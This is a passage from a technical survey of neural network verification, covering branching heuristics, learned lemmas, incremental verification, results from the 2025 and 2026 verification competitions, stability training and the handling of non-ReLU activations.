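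With BaBSR making the later choices, Marabou solved 47 of 235 problems about neuron activation patterns, up from 30. On networks used in databases and video streaming, it solved 94 of 120, up from 82, when combined with Marabou's own selection rule. Results on the larger MNIST networks changed little, ranging from three fewer to six more solved out of 500. In α,β-CROWN, the score measures improvement in the bounds instead. On six image classifiers, the verifier proved 413 properties by branch and bound, up from 411, and the average speedup per network was 15 to 24%.

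Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, choose neurons by where the current proof attempt fails. They take the corner of the box at which the linear lower bound on the margin is lowest, and look for neurons whose relaxations are loose there. Suppose one neuron's pre-activation ranges from −2 to 18 and equals 8 at that corner, and another's ranges from −4 to 4 and equals 0. The second neuron has the looser relaxation at that corner despite its narrower range, because its upper line is 2 above the ReLU there, compared with 1 for the first.

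They count only looseness in the upper line, because the verifier can already tune the slope of the lower one. The table shows the average number of branches and average time per problem.

| Network | BaBSR | New score | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
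| MNIST, convolutional | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

On the wide network, the new score was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of problems, but a few very long searches raised its average time. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and had the lowest average time on three. The new score takes little computation and can replace trial splits, but it doesn't generally beat them on these networks.

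### Learning from splits

Trial splits can also reveal relationships between neurons. In the example, assuming that the original neuron is inactive forces A to be active, so if A is inactive, the original neuron must be active. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a method that collects such rules by testing every unstable neuron in both states with a quick bound computation. If one state is impossible, the neuron is stable over the whole region. The verifier passes the rules to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, and uses it to rule out subproblems without computing more bounds.

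The tests also tighten ordinary bounds. If a third neuron is active in both halves of a trial split, it is active throughout the region. Davis and colleagues left this step out of α,β-CROWN because they considered it unsound with that tool's bounds, which can become looser when other bounds tighten. That seems too cautious, because each half's bounds are valid for that half, so a range that covers both is valid for the whole region, even if it is no tighter than the original range. The lemmas paper, by two of the same authors, proves this and uses the step in α,β-CROWN.

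The table shows results without and with the method. It leaves out counterexamples, and the average number of subproblems covers only completed proofs.

| Verifier and benchmark | Problems | Proofs | Timed out | Mean subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, aircraft networks | 163 | 99 → 124 | 40 → 15 | 1,724 → 795 |
| Marabou, MNIST | 251 | 102 → 137 | 122 → 85 | 16 → 13 |
| Marabou, sentence classifiers | 1,076 | 242 → 266 | 238 → 235 | 3,983 → 2,309 |
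| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A, adversarial | 200 | 91 → 92 | 9 → 8 | 2,447 → 1,583 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A, mixed | 200 | 88 → 90 | 18 → 16 | 4,434 → 2,713 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-B, adversarial | 200 | 95 → 97 | 35 → 33 | 9,096 → 2,652 |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 200 | 131 → 135 | 26 → 22 | 1,684 → 1,763 |

The method helped Marabou far more than α,β-CROWN. On CNN-B, the average number of subproblems fell by 71%, but the average time per proof fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. On the sentence classifiers, Marabou found 21 fewer counterexamples when it used the method. The paper attributes this to changes in the search order, which can delay reaching a branch that contains a counterexample. The tests took up to 6% of the running time in α,β-CROWN, and 19% in Marabou on MNIST.

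A verifier can also reuse results from one problem in the next. When it finds that a branch contains no counterexample, it can record the combination of neuron states that defines the branch. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that such a record, like a neuron's stability, remains valid when the input region shrinks.

This is useful when searching for the largest ε at which a network is robust, which requires many related proofs. On an MNIST network, Marabou completed the search for 185 of 1,000 images instead of 160, and the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds. In a second test, on a controller for docking spacecraft, the verifier halved the input region whenever a proof timed out. Reusing the records reduced the average time from 84 to 44 seconds and settled all 491 problems, two more than without them.

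### What verifiers can handle

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half the participants had voted to include, and nine extended ones. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems in the regular track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437.

In 2026 the same 16 benchmarks contained about 2,700 problems, so α,β-CROWN probably solved more than 90% of the 2025 set. But 1,080 of those problems concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, so a high total is weak evidence that it can verify large networks.

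The 2026 competition had 24 regular and six extended benchmarks, with 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck came second, and its developers at Stony Brook University say they created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, came ninth of 13. It finished ahead of some tools that do split, partly because it attempted every benchmark and they did not.

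The table lists some of the regular benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, with the average time limit per problem.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Problems | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 min |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
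| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 17 min |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 20 min |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. VGG-16 classifies full-size photographs, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. A proof for one of those problems would be far weaker than one that covers changes to the whole image.

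The sentence classifiers are similarly limited. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that classifies those numbers, not the language model. The proof covers a box around the lists for a set of paraphrases.

For image classifiers with up to a few million parameters, current verifiers settle most of the benchmark problems, but not all. With the lookahead lemmas, α,β-CROWN still timed out on 4 to 17% of images in the four benchmarks above, with limits of 200 to 360 seconds. Even on the small aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, Marabou timed out on 15 of its 163 problems, with a limit of 20 minutes per problem.

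### Whether better verifiers replace stability training

The fourth premise of the argument for stable neurons was that the gain persists on networks of useful size. Better verifiers could undermine this premise by making training for stability unnecessary, but so far they haven't.

Many of the networks that current verifiers verify were trained with verification in mind. Kaulen and colleagues note that the CIFAR-100 residual networks were trained using CROWN bounds, and that the competition's object detector was trained adversarially with an L1 penalty. Another benchmark uses a single architecture, with seven layers of 250 neurons, trained in three ways, two of which are meant to make verification easier. The competition's results therefore reflect progress in both training and search, and they don't show that a verifier could handle ordinary networks of the same size. De Palma's verifier,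 for example, could prove hardly any images robust for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

The recent gains from search are also small compared with those from grafting and certified training. Across the four α,β-CROWN benchmarks in the table of lemmas, the new method raised the number of proofs from 405 to 414 out of 800 problems. Grafting and certified training, which change the network, have raised provable accuracy by tens of percentage points but often lowered ordinary accuracy.

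Unstable neurons still make problems harder for the newest verifiers. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark was made by destabilising neurons in older problems, because many existing benchmarks had become too easy or too hard to reveal differences between verifiers.

It is less clear whether the gains from training and search multiply. Xu and colleagues showed that the RS loss speeds up several modern verifiers, so the gains at least add to each other. A full test would compare networks with and without stability training on verifiers with and without the new search methods, but none of the 2026 search papers includes one.

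There is reason to expect some overlap. Suppose the number of subproblems is 2^(0.5n), where n is the number of unstable neurons. Suppose also that a better verifier lowers the factor from 0.5 to 0.4, and that training reduces n from 40 to 20.

| | 40 unstable neurons | 20 unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Old verifier, factor 0.5 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| Better verifier, factor 0.4 | 65,536 | 256 |

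The better verifier is 16 times as fast on the original network but only 4 times as fast on the trained one. Using the better verifier and the trained network together gives a speedup of 4,096 times, which is much more than either gives alone but only a quarter of the product of their separate speedups. A better search gives no further speedup on problems that the verifier can settle without splitting.

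Near a time or memory limit, the combined effect of the two changes on provable accuracy could instead be larger than the sum of their separate effects, because both may be needed to finish a proof within the limit.

### Activations other than ReLU

The idea of a stable neuron also applies directly to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The function still consists of two straight lines, so a neuron that stays on one of them is linear and needs no split.

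Smooth functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, have no straight segments. A verifier can split the neuron's range and enclose each part of the curve between lines, but some error always remains. A straight line between the ends of a range of width 2 can differ from the sigmoid by up to about 0.05, and halving the range reduces this limit to about 0.01. A ReLU needs only one split, at zero, because it is linear on each side, but the verifier may have to split a sigmoid neuron again. The error is small when the range is narrow or lies where the curve is nearly flat.

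In transformers, the design behind current language models, a verifier would have to approximate the attention layers even if every ReLU were stable. These layers multiply together quantities that both depend on the input, and pass the results through softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Neither operation becomes linear when the signs of its inputs are fixed.

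α,β-CROWN supports transformers and can split on general nonlinear functions, but the networks in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark are tiny. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers also replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The problems use ε = 1/255, half the smaller radius common in research on ReLU networks.

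For one of the two networks, the designers added an interval-based loss with a weight of 0.01 to adversarial training. Such losses reward narrow bounds, so they still make sense for smooth functions and attention. The RS loss rewards lower and upper bounds with the same sign, which guarantees linearity only for functions that are linear on each side of zero, such as ReLU.
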